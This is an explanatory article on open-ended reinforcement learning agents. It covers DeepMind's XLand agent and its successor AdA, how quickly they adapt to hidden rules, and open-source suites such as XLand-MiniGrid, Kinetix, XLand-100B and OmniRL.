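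In another game, each player had to bring one of two spheres to its own floor. Later snapshots more often chose the sphere the other player was not after, although this did not reliably increase their reward. They may have predicted a conflict, or they may have learned to avoid whatever another player is heading for. In a version of the game of chicken, where two players do badly if both try to dominate, later snapshots cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated early snapshots. The agent could have been adjusting to its partner's skill, or it could have been taking any opening to dominate, since a weak partner leaves more of them.

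### Changing the goal midway

In training, an agent's goal never changed during an episode. To test whether the agent could handle a change, the team drew 500 tasks with single-condition goals from the test set and made the other players stand still. The agent pursued one goal for 450 steps, then received a different one for the remaining 900. Its scores were almost identical to those it got when the team erased its memory at the moment of the change, as if a new episode had begun.

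The agent may have replanned when its goal changed, but it would have done equally well by looking up its current goal at every step and reacting to it. The architecture makes the second explanation plausible because the recurrent memory processes what the agent sees without receiving the goal, which enters only afterward, in the goal-attention module. The old goal therefore had no direct way to stay in memory.

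The comparison also offers weak evidence that the agent does not plan. The agent that kept its memory had already spent 450 steps in the world, which should have given a planner with a map of it a head start, but it showed no advantage. The tasks may have been too simple for a map to help, or confusion caused by the change may have canceled out the benefit.

### What the internal activity represented

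Stooke and colleagues also tested which facts about the game they could read from the network's activity. They recorded activity in the memory, the module that encodes the goal, and the goal-attention module. The sample was 30,000 episodes according to the main text, but 3,000 episodes with 60 moments taken from each according to the appendix. For each part of the network, they fitted a Kohonen network, a map of 900 reference points on which similar patterns of activity lie close together. They then used the reference point nearest to the current activity to try to predict whether a statement such as "the agent is holding something" was true.

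They counted a fact as represented if the guesses reached a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of true cases guessed right + share of false cases guessed right).

If the agent is being rewarded in 10% of moments, a classifier that always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

By this standard, the network represented whether the episode was in its early stages, whether the agent was holding an object, and whether it was in a rewarding state. The policy does not receive the reward as input, so the network had to infer from the image whether the goal was satisfied. However, training encouraged this directly. One part of the network was trained on the correct answers to predict which of the goal's conditions were true, and its output fed into the goal-attention module.

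An agent can recognize success without planning, just as someone trying lock combinations at random can tell when the lock opens. Planning involves situations that have not happened yet, so evidence for it would have to show, for example, that the network represented the slab as a ramp before the throw, or several arrangements of the cubes before choosing one. The value estimates concern the future, but each is a single number for the expected return and contains no sequence of moves.

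The team also found that the network accurately represented only the conditions in the option it was currently pursuing, not all the conditions in its goal. This would be a poor basis for comparing options in detail, although a 900-point map may miss information that a finer method would detect.

### Tool use or luck

The ramp caused the most debate. In *Did they or didn't they learn tool use* (2021), a LessWrong post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called it the most impressive result but asked whether it was "really true, or just cherry-picked". The videos showed the agent climbing to a higher floor several times. Yet in the paper's list of hand-written tasks, the agent earned no reward on Tool Use Climb 1, where it must use objects to reach a higher floor. A chart in DeepMind's announcement showed a score above zero for tool use. Kokotajlo wondered whether the paper had a typo. Someone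 who replied, drawing on the paper's account of the failures, guessed instead that the agent sometimes managed one ramp but failed when it needed more.

The list also conflicts with the paper's text on the smaller of two gap tasks. The list shows the agent earning some reward, while the text describes agents falling into the chasm. Swapping the entries for the climb and the smaller gap would resolve both conflicts, but nobody in the discussion established that the entries had been switched by mistake.

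In the main LessWrong thread, *DeepMind: Generally Capable Agents Emerge from Open-Ended Play* (2021), one commenter observed that the agent sometimes seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until one worked. It could recognize success but was less able to plan for it. Another replied that this strategy is harder to learn than it sounds, because the agent has to apply it to the right objects, use it only when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as something works. The two comments are compatible, because learning a widely useful heuristic from varied training can be a real achievement even if the heuristic involves no planning.

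Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and later led the study with the invisible coin, argued in *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021) that the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games, not for solving problems in general. Shah warned readers against concluding that the agents could do "general planning". Shah thought an agent copes with changes in a feature only if that feature varied in training. The falls into the chasm fit this view well, but the ramp fits it less well unless throwing and freezing objects had been useful in training for other reasons.

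Success rates over repeated runs would have settled whether the videos were typical, but they could not have ruled out luck. Suppose the agent throws 40 objects per episode and each throw has a 5% chance of producing a usable ramp. It then succeeds in

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

of episodes without ever intending to build one. This may be how behavior can look accidental and still recur consistently.

The number of throws before success is more informative. In this example, an agent that relies on luck would need 20 throws on average, while one that builds the ramp on purpose would need only a few. The five seconds in the published episode would be strong evidence if they were typical, but weak evidence if someone picked that episode from many. The team could also have counted how often the agent chose slabs over spheres, and compared the agent with a control that throws objects at random but climbs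 any ramp that results. Such measurements could have shown that the agent built ramps on purpose, but not whether it was following a plan or a learned rule such as "lean slabs against ledges".

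## AdA: learning new rules within minutes

The XLand agent never had to discover how a game worked, because objects behaved the same way in every task and the agent received its goal as input. In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained a successor called AdA on tasks whose rules vary and are often hidden. The team reports in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that AdA improves at such tasks over repeated attempts while its weights stay fixed.

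### Rules that create and destroy objects

XLand 2.0 keeps the 3D worlds and first-person view that Stooke and colleagues built, and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "a yellow sphere is near a black cube", and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it vanish and the listed ones, if any, appear. Goals are simpler than in the first XLand, each consisting of one condition or its negation, so most of the difficulty now comes from the rules.

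A task can show the agent all its rules or hide parts of them. It may hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that the rule exists. It may also hide one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule, such as touching or holding.

To make a single-player task, the generator picks a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. It also adds as many as ten distracting objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only useless ones. An agent that triggers every rule it finds may make the task unsolvable for the rest of the attempt.

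The team estimates at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The tasks all combine the same 12 kinds of object (four shapes in three colors) and four relations, so they are less varied than this number suggests, as was also true of the tasks in the first XLand.

### One task over three trials

AdA attempts each task several times. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds (75 to 300 agent steps). The task then resets, except for the direction the agent faces. An episode is all the trials on one task, whereas in the systems covered so far it was a single attempt.

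In a hand-written task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but the world does not contain one at first. One hidden rule creates the cube from objects that are present, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. Suppose, for example, that a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid turn into a black cube when they touch, but the same sphere and a black pyramid vanish when they touch. The agent cannot tell from its first view which pair is the right one. The world also has drops that the agent cannot climb back up, so carrying objects around at random is risky.

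In one published episode, AdA triggered the wrong rule in the first trial and scored 0. In the second, with 20 seconds of experience, it made the cube and scored 13. In the third, it took a more efficient route and scored 16. The team also averaged many runs of this task, and the average score rose with the number of trials.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe a network with memory as two functions. At step t it receives an input xₜ, which includes its last action and reward, and combines it with its stored state s:

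yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

The output y determines the next action. The weights inside f and g are set during training and then stay the same, but s keeps changing. Two agents with identical weights can therefore act differently if they have had different experiences.

AdA's task 3 Spheres Jumbled shows what this is worth. Holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and there is time to reach only one sphere per trial. An agent without memory can do no better than guess, so it succeeds in a third of trials. An agent with memory also has a ⅓ chance in the first trial. In the second, it returns to the right sphere if it has found it and otherwise picks one of the other two, so its chance is

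⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔.

By the third trial it is certain to succeed.

A network uses its memory this way only if training rewards it. The team therefore kept AdA's memory between trials, erased it only between episodes, and trained the network to maximize reward over the whole episode. If trying an unknown rule in the first trial leads to more reward in the second, training makes the network more likely both to experiment and to use the result later. This method, called meta-reinforcement learning, trains a network across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Unlike the XLand agent, AdA receives its reward as an input, so it can tell directly whether an experiment worked.

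### Memory, task selection and a teacher

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier steps. At each step, the network combines the image, goal, visible rules, last action and last reward into one list of numbers, compares it with the stored activity, and draws on the most relevant parts. The Transformer-XL has six layers, each storing activity from 300 steps. Because the activity stored in a higher layer already contains information from earlier steps, the memory can in theory reach back 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps, which is four minutes, or six trials of the maximum length.

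The main single-player agent had 353 million weights, 169 million of them in its Transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps on episodes of one to six trials. This took four weeks on 64 Google TPUs, and the agent was still improving when training ended.

Its tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, generated in advance. A modified form of Prioritized Level Replay selected among them, using the size of the agent's prediction error as its estimate of regret:

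score = |r + γV′ − V|

where r is the reward at a step, and V and V′ are the agent's value estimates before and after it. The algorithm averages this error over the last trial only. In early trials, large errors are to be expected because the agent is experimenting. In the last trial, they suggest that it still has something to learn about the task.

For its first four billion training steps, AdA also learned from a smaller teacher that had 23 million Transformer weights and had already trained for 25 billion steps. AdA chose its own actions, and an extra term in the training loss pulled its action probabilities toward the teacher's for the same situation.

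### A learned model, but no search

The team calls AdA's training method model-based. It uses the algorithm Muesli, which trains a small recurrent network, the model, alongside the policy. Given the agent's current internal state and a sequence of actions, the model predicts the coming rewards, value estimates and action probabilities. During training, it predicts four steps ahead, or about half a second of play.

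Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, give the model two uses, both in training. First, learning to make these predictions improves the internal representations that the policy shares. Second, the model estimates the value of each possible action a by looking one step ahead:

q(a) = r̂(a) + γv̂(a)

where r̂ and v̂ are the predicted reward and the predicted value of the next state. Subtracting the value of the current state gives the advantage A(a), and training moves the policy toward

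new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(clip(A(a), −1, 1)).

An action that looks better than average thus becomes more likely, with its probability multiplied by at most e ≈ 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

A Muesli agent takes its action probabilities directly from the policy network, so it does not use the four-step predictions to search over courses of action. In AdA, the probabilities come from a copy of the network that lags slightly behind the one being trained. Hessel and colleagues also tested a Muesli variant that used deep search at evaluation time in Go, and it closed part of the gap between Muesli and an agent that always searches. The description of AdA includes no such search.

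"Model-based" here means only that a learned model helped to train the policy. It leaves open whether AdA compares possible futures when it acts. The Transformer could have learned to make such comparisons within its layers, and training it to support predictions about the next half second may have helped.

### Results on 1,000 unseen tasks

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, none of which repeated a combination of goal and rules from training. Scores are relative to a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks, so a score of 1 matches that version's best trial but is not necessarily optimal. The table shows scores in the last trial of each episode, taken from the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

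| Measure | One trial | Thirteen trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| 20th-percentile score | 0.04 | 0.61 |

With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. The improvement at the 20th percentile is the most striking because the agent earned almost nothing on these tasks at first. AdA's zero-shot scores matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse. It earned some reward on 88% of tasks at the first attempt.

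Four hand-written tasks called Same Signature help distinguish learning the rules from learning the layout, since knowing the layout better could be enough to raise an agent's score in later trials. According to the project page for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the tasks share one world, one set of objects and the same number of fully hidden rules, so they look identical until the agent acts. In the easiest task, bringing together two objects of the same color creates the goal object, and the team saw AdA try different objects until it found the rule.

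The team also trained a larger agent, with 265 million weights in its Transformer, on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks. On 216 cooperative test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of this agent did far better than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the work. But a random partner can trigger dead-end rules, so part of the difference may come from damage that a passive partner would not have done.

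### Comparison with people

One hundred people played 30 of the hand-written single-player tasks, after practicing on 23 others to learn the controls and the kinds of rules. Each person attempted a given task in only one episode, of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials, because people cannot erase their memory between episodes. This left about 19 episodes for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players'. The players had complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also rescaled each side's results to its own range, which put AdA's curve above the human one. The comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts to these tasks as quickly as people do, within a few minutes. But the people had practiced on 23 tasks, while AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or more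 than 400 years of play at its normal speed.

On a few tasks, either people or AdA succeeded, but not both. In Spacer Tool, the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. People solved this by pushing them with a third object, but AdA failed. The team says such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Only AdA solved a version of Small Workstation with all its rules visible. The player must combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off the edge, and the team attributes the human failures to the difficulty of the controls.

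### Learning from a demonstration

AdA can also learn from a trial it did not play. The team let a fine-tuned agent control the first trial while AdA received the usual observations, then gave AdA control of the remaining trials. Although AdA had never trained on demonstrations, its median score on the 30 hand-written tasks was higher with a demonstration than without one at every number of trials, but remained below the demonstrator's own score.

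Demonstrations helped most with short routes and with solutions that used one or two rules. When a solution needed three or more, AdA usually retained only some of them and went back to experimenting. Long routes may have exceeded its memory.

In one task, the agent had to choose between a path to a yellow cube on the right and one to a black cube on the left. When the goal was the yellow cube, AdA kept going left for several trials. After one human demonstration, it reliably went right. Human demonstrations did not help with Spacer Tool, or with finding a cube that was visible from the start but reachable only by a long, winding path. The earlier XLand agent had failed a similar task. AdA can thus use a demonstration to choose among things it can already do, but in these tests it did not learn a new ability from one.

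### What the method depends on

The team changed one part of the method at a time to see what mattered, starting with memory. They compared a Transformer with two recurrent networks of the same total size. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but one with access to 64 stored records of its earlier activity achieved most of the Transformer's performance. Retrieving specific past moments therefore seems to matter more than the Transformer design itself.

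Task selection also mattered. Agents trained on randomly sampled tasks did much worse than those trained with either replay or a filter that, like the one in the first XLand, compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. Replay beat the filter, especially over many trials. Rutherford and colleagues later found that replay scores based on value estimates tracked regret poorly in their navigation tasks, but selecting tasks with an imperfect score can still work far better than sampling them randomly when most tasks are too easy or too hard.

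The largest network, a Transformer with 265 million weights, needed a teacher. Without a teacher, it did worse after 22 billion steps than a Transformer with 23 million weights, but with a teacher it did clearly better. A teacher helped even when it was the same size as the student and its own training counted toward the total. The team suspects that networks learn harmful representations early in training, which a student starting from scratch can avoid.

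Each of these experiments used a single random seed per configuration. To justify this, the team trained one version of AdA, with 76 million weights, from five seeds. The standard deviation was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. Noise of that size is unlikely to explain the large effects above. But other configurations may vary more, particularly a large network without a teacher, where training may be less stable.

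### Larger networks and longer memories

The team also trained Transformers with 6 to 265 million weights for 75 billion steps each. Larger ones scored higher, and the benefit grew with the number of trials. When the team plotted −log(1 − score) against the logarithm of the number of weights N, the points lay roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

1 − score ≈ C × N^(−α)

for constants C and α. If α were 0.3, for instance, a network with ten times as many weights would have half the shortfall from a perfect score. The largest network had only about 44 times as many weights as the smallest, however, which is a short range for establishing such a law. None of the networks had finished improving either.

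Comparing networks after equal numbers of steps also favors large ones, because each of their steps takes more computation. The amount of computation that trained the smallest network for 97 billion steps trained the largest for only 5 billion. With that amount, performance peaked at about 57 million weights. The team thinks that inefficient code for choosing actions put the large networks at a disadvantage. When it counted only the computation used for learning, larger networks still performed better, but by a smaller margin than after equal numbers of steps.

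Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also improved performance, even when the agents were compared at the same amount of compute. Scores for five trials, which take at most 1,500 steps, kept rising as the memory grew beyond 1,800. The network evidently can't make full use of its theoretical memory length. The team attributes this to the network drawing more easily on activity it has stored directly than on older information that survives only as a trace in later activity.

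### Two pools of tasks

One experiment varied the number of training tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to give 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to give 25 billion tasks. The team trained Transformers with 23 million and 75 million weights on each pool for 25 billion steps. Both networks did better with the larger pool, particularly at the 20th percentile, and the larger network gained more.

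Comparing only two pool sizes shows the direction of the effect, but not how performance changes as the pool grows. The results would fit steady improvement with every tenfold increase, or a plateau that begins just past 200 million tasks. The pools also differed in both worlds and games, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of new layouts from that of new rules.

Nor could the agents have come close to exhausting either pool. Each selected task stayed in training for at least 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps can have covered at most

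25 billion / (30 × 75) ≈ 11 million tasks,

less than 6% of the smaller pool. Agents trained on it met few tasks they had already practiced, but each world and each game came up ten or more times as often as in the larger pool. If repetition explains the difference, the relevant quantities are the thousands of worlds and hundreds of thousands of games, and the headline figures of millions and billions are misleading.

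Another experiment suggests that the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. The team replaced the 4,000 worlds with one empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of its objects, which slightly increased the total number of tasks. With the empty room, performance declined once the Transformer had more than 42 million weights, whereas with the varied worlds it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The two sets of agents had different teachers and faced different test tasks, so varied terrain may not account for the whole effect.

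### Bayes-optimal learning as a standard

AdA's rising scores show that it learned some procedure for using experience. According to one theory, that procedure should be Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the true probability of each task, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and acts to maximize its expected return over the rest of the episode. It experiments exactly when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it. Earlier theoretical work argued that meta-reinforcement learning, if it fully succeeds, must produce this behavior, because training rewards average return over the same distribution of tasks.

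Mikulik and colleagues tested this on problems simple enough to have a known optimal solution. They trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and on four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. In one of them, each option pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and all probabilities are equally likely beforehand. After s successes and f failures, the expected payoff of an option is

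(s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

so an option with three successes and one failure is worth 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The order of the outcomes makes no difference, and an optimal agent needs to remember only the two counts for each option.

The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. To compare their internal states, the researchers trained a separate network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating the trained network's states into optimal ones worked well, but the reverse was often less accurate, probably because the trained networks keep unnecessary detail, such as whether a success came before or after a failure.

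These results make it plausible that AdA approximates Bayesian learning, but they do not establish it. Mikulik and colleagues note that their conclusion holds when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. AdA's training had not converged, and no one can calculate the optimal policy for XLand 2.0 to compare with AdA's.

More recent experiments show that the result can fail even in small problems. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) included a bandit task with 11 options. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays 1 or less, but the amount reveals which option pays 5. A conventional meta-trained agent learned to try the eleventh option first, but failed to use the information consistently. An agent whose memory was trained to predict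 its next observation and reward learned the optimal policy.

AdA is between these two designs, since Muesli trains it to predict rewards, values and actions but not observations. AdA is also far larger than either agent, so the experiment cannot establish how it works, but the experiment does show that an agent can learn to gather information without learning to use it well.

### Where AdA's adaptation stops

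AdA receives the number of remaining trials as an input, and a Bayes-optimal agent with eight trials ahead might give up reward in the first to learn more. But AdA's first-trial scores were almost exactly the same whether it had one trial or eight. Experimenting early may not reduce reward in these tasks, in which case AdA's behavior is optimal. The team also suggests that training may have discouraged giving up early reward, because it counted rewards from every trial and gave later ones less weight.

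Agents trained on up to six trials continued to improve beyond six, but not past 13. To find out why, the team raised the maximum in training to 24 trials. They also extended the memory to 7,200 steps by using a recurrent network to summarize the steps and storing only every fourth one. The new agents kept adapting for more than 30 minutes, so there was still something left to learn after 13 trials. Training on more trials helped even with the original memory, whereas a longer memory without more training trials did not. Forgetting therefore didn't fully explain why the earlier agents stopped improving. The procedure AdA had learned was partly fitted to the length of its training episodes.

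Moeini and colleagues raise a simpler possibility, that an agent uses its first attempts to identify the most similar training task. This is hard to distinguish from Bayesian learning here, because on tasks from the training distribution a Bayes-optimal agent also mostly works out which task it faces. A small set of learned rules, such as "try pairs of objects, repeat what earned a reward and avoid what made things vanish", would also produce rising scores on many of these tasks. AdA's failures with Spacer Tool, even after a demonstration, suggest that what it learned depends heavily on the kinds of solutions common in training.

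Deciding between these accounts would require examining the network's internal activity. The AdA team published scores and trajectories but, unlike Stooke and colleagues, did not report which facts about a task they could read from that activity. No later study of AdA's internals appears to have been published.

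## Open-source suites: XLand-MiniGrid, Kinetix and random worlds

Because DeepMind has not released its XLand simulators, several groups have built simpler ones that are fast enough for a small laboratory to train agents for billions of steps.

### Running the simulator on the GPU

Conventionally, the game runs on CPUs and the neural network on a graphics processor (GPU). Observations and actions have to pass between them at every step, which slows training. Researchers now write many simulators in JAX, a library that compiles code for GPUs and TPUs. The game and the network then share one chip, which runs thousands of copies of the game at once.

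*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared its physics engine with the older one it was based on. During training on a single GPU, the new engine ran 824,000 steps per second, compared with 24,000 for a similar setup with the older engine. Without a network to train, the new engine was only about 4.5 times as fast, so most of the gain came from keeping simulation and training on one chip.

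This design favors small worlds with simple rules, because all copies of the game must execute the same instructions. At every step, the engine computes a possible collision between every pair of shapes, even though most are not touching.

### Physics levels from a generator

Kinetix levels are two-dimensional scenes made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from any red one. It controls every motor and thruster in the scene, so it may have to drive a car in one level and make a leg hop in the next. It also receives the exact position and velocity of every object and therefore needs no memory. The experiments test zero-shot generalization and fine-tuning, but not in-context adaptation.

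The generator starts with an empty scene and adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to earlier ones. It makes sure each level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It then discards levels that are solved even if the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, which is hard to detect in advance. Matthews and colleagues therefore use sampling for learnability to select 1,024 training levels at a time from 12,288 random ones.

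The team trained agents on generated levels for five billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-designed levels. The agents solved most of the small levels on the first attempt and fewer of the medium ones. On the large levels they improved slowly and unevenly, perhaps partly because large random levels are more often impossible. The result resembles XLand's success on hand-written tasks, except that the Kinetix generator could in principle have produced all 74 test levels, whereas XLand's generator could not have produced some of its test tasks.

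In another test, the team put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the scene and measured whether the agent moved underneath it. The agent did this well with a car and a thruster-driven body, less well with a snake, and only to some extent with 2,000 randomly generated bodies. It had evidently learned something general about moving unfamiliar bodies, though its control was far from perfect.

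The choice of training levels mattered, as it had in XLand. Sampling for learnability beat domain randomization at every level size, and on large levels domain randomization produced agents that did worse than random play. Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL were no better than domain randomization. Replay therefore did not help in Kinetix as it had with AdA, but the two teams scored levels differently. The AdA team used prediction errors in the last trial, while Matthews and colleagues used MaxMC, which had tracked regret poorly in JaxNav.

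### Fine-tuning and a car that must reverse

For each large hand-designed level, Matthews and colleagues trained one agent from scratch and fine-tuned a copy of a general agent already trained on medium levels. The fine-tuned agents usually learned much faster. They became competent at hard levels with a hopping robot and a walking robot. The general agent could not solve these levels without fine-tuning, and the agents trained from scratch could not solve them consistently. In one level with large obstacles, however, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the agent trained from scratch.

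The clearest case is Car-Ramp, where a car must first back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The agent receives a small bonus for getting closer to the goal and a penalty for moving away, so backing away reduces its reward. Agents trained from scratch did not reach the goal once in a billion steps. A general agent trained on large levels reached it in about 5% of first attempts. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, that gives about 100 successes in the first round of episodes, which is plenty for PPO to learn from. After a little fine-tuning, the agent succeeded reliably.

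Matthews and colleagues stress that they saw this pattern in only 2 of the 74 levels. Reversing first could be a sign of planning, but an agent that had merely learned to reverse in some generated levels would also sometimes succeed.

These experiments reproduce, on modest hardware, XLand's finding that fine-tuning a general agent can beat training from scratch. A billion steps of general training took 7 to 14 hours on one GPU, so five billion took three days at most.

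### Hidden rules on a grid

XLand-MiniGrid is closer to AdA's setting because the agent has to discover how each task works. Nikulin and colleagues moved AdA's production rules onto a two-dimensional grid. In one task, the agent must put a blue pyramid next to a purple square to create a red circle, then put the red circle next to a green one. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle instead makes the task impossible to complete.

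The generator builds tasks much as AdA's did. Nikulin and colleagues supply four benchmarks, called trivial, small, medium and high, each with a million combinations of a goal and rules. Medium and high also come in versions with three million. The trivial tasks have a goal but no rules, while the most complex tasks have up to 18.

The grid is easier to see and move around in than AdA's 3D worlds, but the baseline agent receives less information than AdA did, because it sees neither the goal nor the rules. The objects also change places at every trial, so an agent cannot improve over trials just by memorizing where they are.

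The baseline is a PPO agent with a recurrent memory that persists between trials. Even with 25 trials per task, its scores were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. Training on the high benchmark for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main single-player agent received, did not fix this. When the team left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those goals than on the ones it had trained on, even in the trivial benchmark. AdA was not tested this way, since its 1,000 test tasks were new combinations of parts it had seen in training.

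The open version has not reproduced AdA's fast adaptation. This is weak evidence against DeepMind's result, because the baseline is much simpler than AdA. In DeepMind's experiments, a plain recurrent network also failed to adapt. The trillion-step run suggests that more experience alone does not make up for a weaker method.

### Learning from records of learning

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, tried a different way to produce in-context adaptation. They trained a separate agent on each of nearly 29,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks and recorded each agent's play as it improved. The resulting dataset contains more than 100 billion steps and took 50,000 GPU hours to collect.

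Algorithm Distillation then trains a transformer to predict each agent's next action from the preceding part of its record. Since the agents in the records improve over time, the transformer can predict their actions well only if it learns to improve too. The team tested it on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes each. When trained on a smaller dataset of 10,000 trivial tasks, the transformer raised its average return from about 0.28 to 0.4 over those episodes. The transformer did adapt, but the agents in that dataset had reached an average of 0.915. When trained on the main dataset, it improved faster but reached a similar final return.

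The transformer also struggled on training tasks that required several rules, so poor generalization is not the only problem. Discovering the rules may be harder than using them. To prepare for data collection, the team had trained an agent on 65,000 tasks with the goal and rules visible, and it handled new tasks "quite well" on the first attempt.

A rival method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict the best action in the current situation from an unordered collection of past steps. It failed even on trivial tasks. Nikulin and colleagues link the failure to partial observability, since the agent sees only a 5×5 patch of the grid and an unordered collection does not show where it has just been.

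The dataset contains 32 records per task. The team points out that researchers could vary the number of tasks while holding the amount of data constant by training on one record from each of 30,000 tasks or on all 32 records from each of about 900.

### From 100 to 128,000 random worlds

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in much more abstract tasks. Its generator, AnyMDP, produces worlds consisting only of numbered states, up to five actions, and random tables that determine where each action leads and what reward it gives. The worlds share no geometry or objects that an agent could rely on, and each has its own dynamics, so they differ from one another more deeply than maze layouts do.

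Completely random tables tend to produce trivial tasks. AnyMDP therefore arranges the states in an order, lets the agent move only a few places at a time, and puts the most valuable states at the far end. An agent acting at random usually drifts back toward the start. If each state were visited a quarter as often as the one before it, this agent would visit the state ten places after the first about one millionth as often as the first.

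The team trained a network called OmniRL on sequences of play by good and bad policies. At every step it learned to predict the optimal action, which the team could calculate because the tables were known. On new worlds with 64 states, OmniRL covered 91% of the distance from random to optimal play within 25 episodes. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch, reached 84% after about 5,100 episodes.

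OmniRL also adapted to several standard test problems that were not in its training data, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, though the team had to simplify some observations and adjust rewards. A version trained on worlds from an older random generator did far worse on most of these problems, so the kind of random world matters as well as the number.

To vary the number of tasks, Wang and colleagues trained on 128,000 sequences drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 worlds with 16 states each. They measured how far experience in a world reduced the network's prediction loss L:

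gain after t steps = 1 − Lₜ / L₀

| Training worlds | Best gain, training worlds | Best gain, unseen worlds | Steps to reach 80% gain in unseen worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | never |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | never |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The gain in unseen worlds more than doubled when the number of training worlds rose from 1,000 to 10,000, then barely changed as more were added. With 100 worlds, the network needed only 880 steps to reach an 80% gain in worlds it had trained on, but experience hardly helped it in new ones. As training continued, it got worse in new worlds while improving in familiar ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had memorized the worlds and used its experience only to recognize which one it was in. This is the simpler form of adaptation that Moeini and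 colleagues describe. With more worlds, memorizing became impractical and the network had to learn each one from experience, which took longer.

These four sizes give a more detailed picture than AdA's two task pools. However, the threshold of about 10,000 applies to tiny, fully visible worlds, and the gain is in how well the network predicts optimal actions, not in how much reward it earns.

### Ten domains and one model

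The tasks within each of these suites share a simulator or a format. By contrast, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains. The tasks include controlling robot hands, driving in simulation, and heating and cooling buildings, and 42 of them come from Kinetix. The model is a modified Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the kind of model that had failed in XLand-MiniGrid.

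They held out 46 tasks for testing and scored the model so that 0% equals random play and 100% equals the expert that supplied the demonstrations. Given 2,500 steps of expert play on the new task, the model scored between 78% and 102% in four domains, including driving and building control. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but fell behind in the other two, which involve manipulating objects with a robot arm or two robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model uses information well but has limited ability to explore to find it.

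Some of the held-out tasks are familiar ones with changed physical parameters, so they are a weaker test than tasks with new rules. The model has separate input and output components for each group of tasks with the same format, and cannot transfer to an entirely new domain. Its predecessor, *Vintix* (2025), was trained on a smaller dataset and did worse on unseen tasks. But the newer model also uses a different training method, so the improvement cannot be credited to the additional tasks alone.

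Another suite from 2026 generates research problems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen, in which an AI agent must improve parts of a machine learning algorithm. For a research area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the software, the number of tasks is

N = 6b(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

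The last factor counts the ways to assign the datasets to development, testing or neither, with at least one for development and one for testing. Once there are several datasets, adding one more roughly triples the total, which helps explain how DiscoGen reaches about 100 billion tasks. Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's prompt on these tasks without changing the network's weights. Tuning on more tasks improved the agent's results, including in research areas left out of the tuning.

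### Untested at DeepMind's scale

None of these experiments tested AdA's large Transformer, task selection and teacher together on tasks with hidden rules, so it is unclear whether the full method would succeed in XLand-MiniGrid or whether AdA's results depend on something specific to XLand 2.0.

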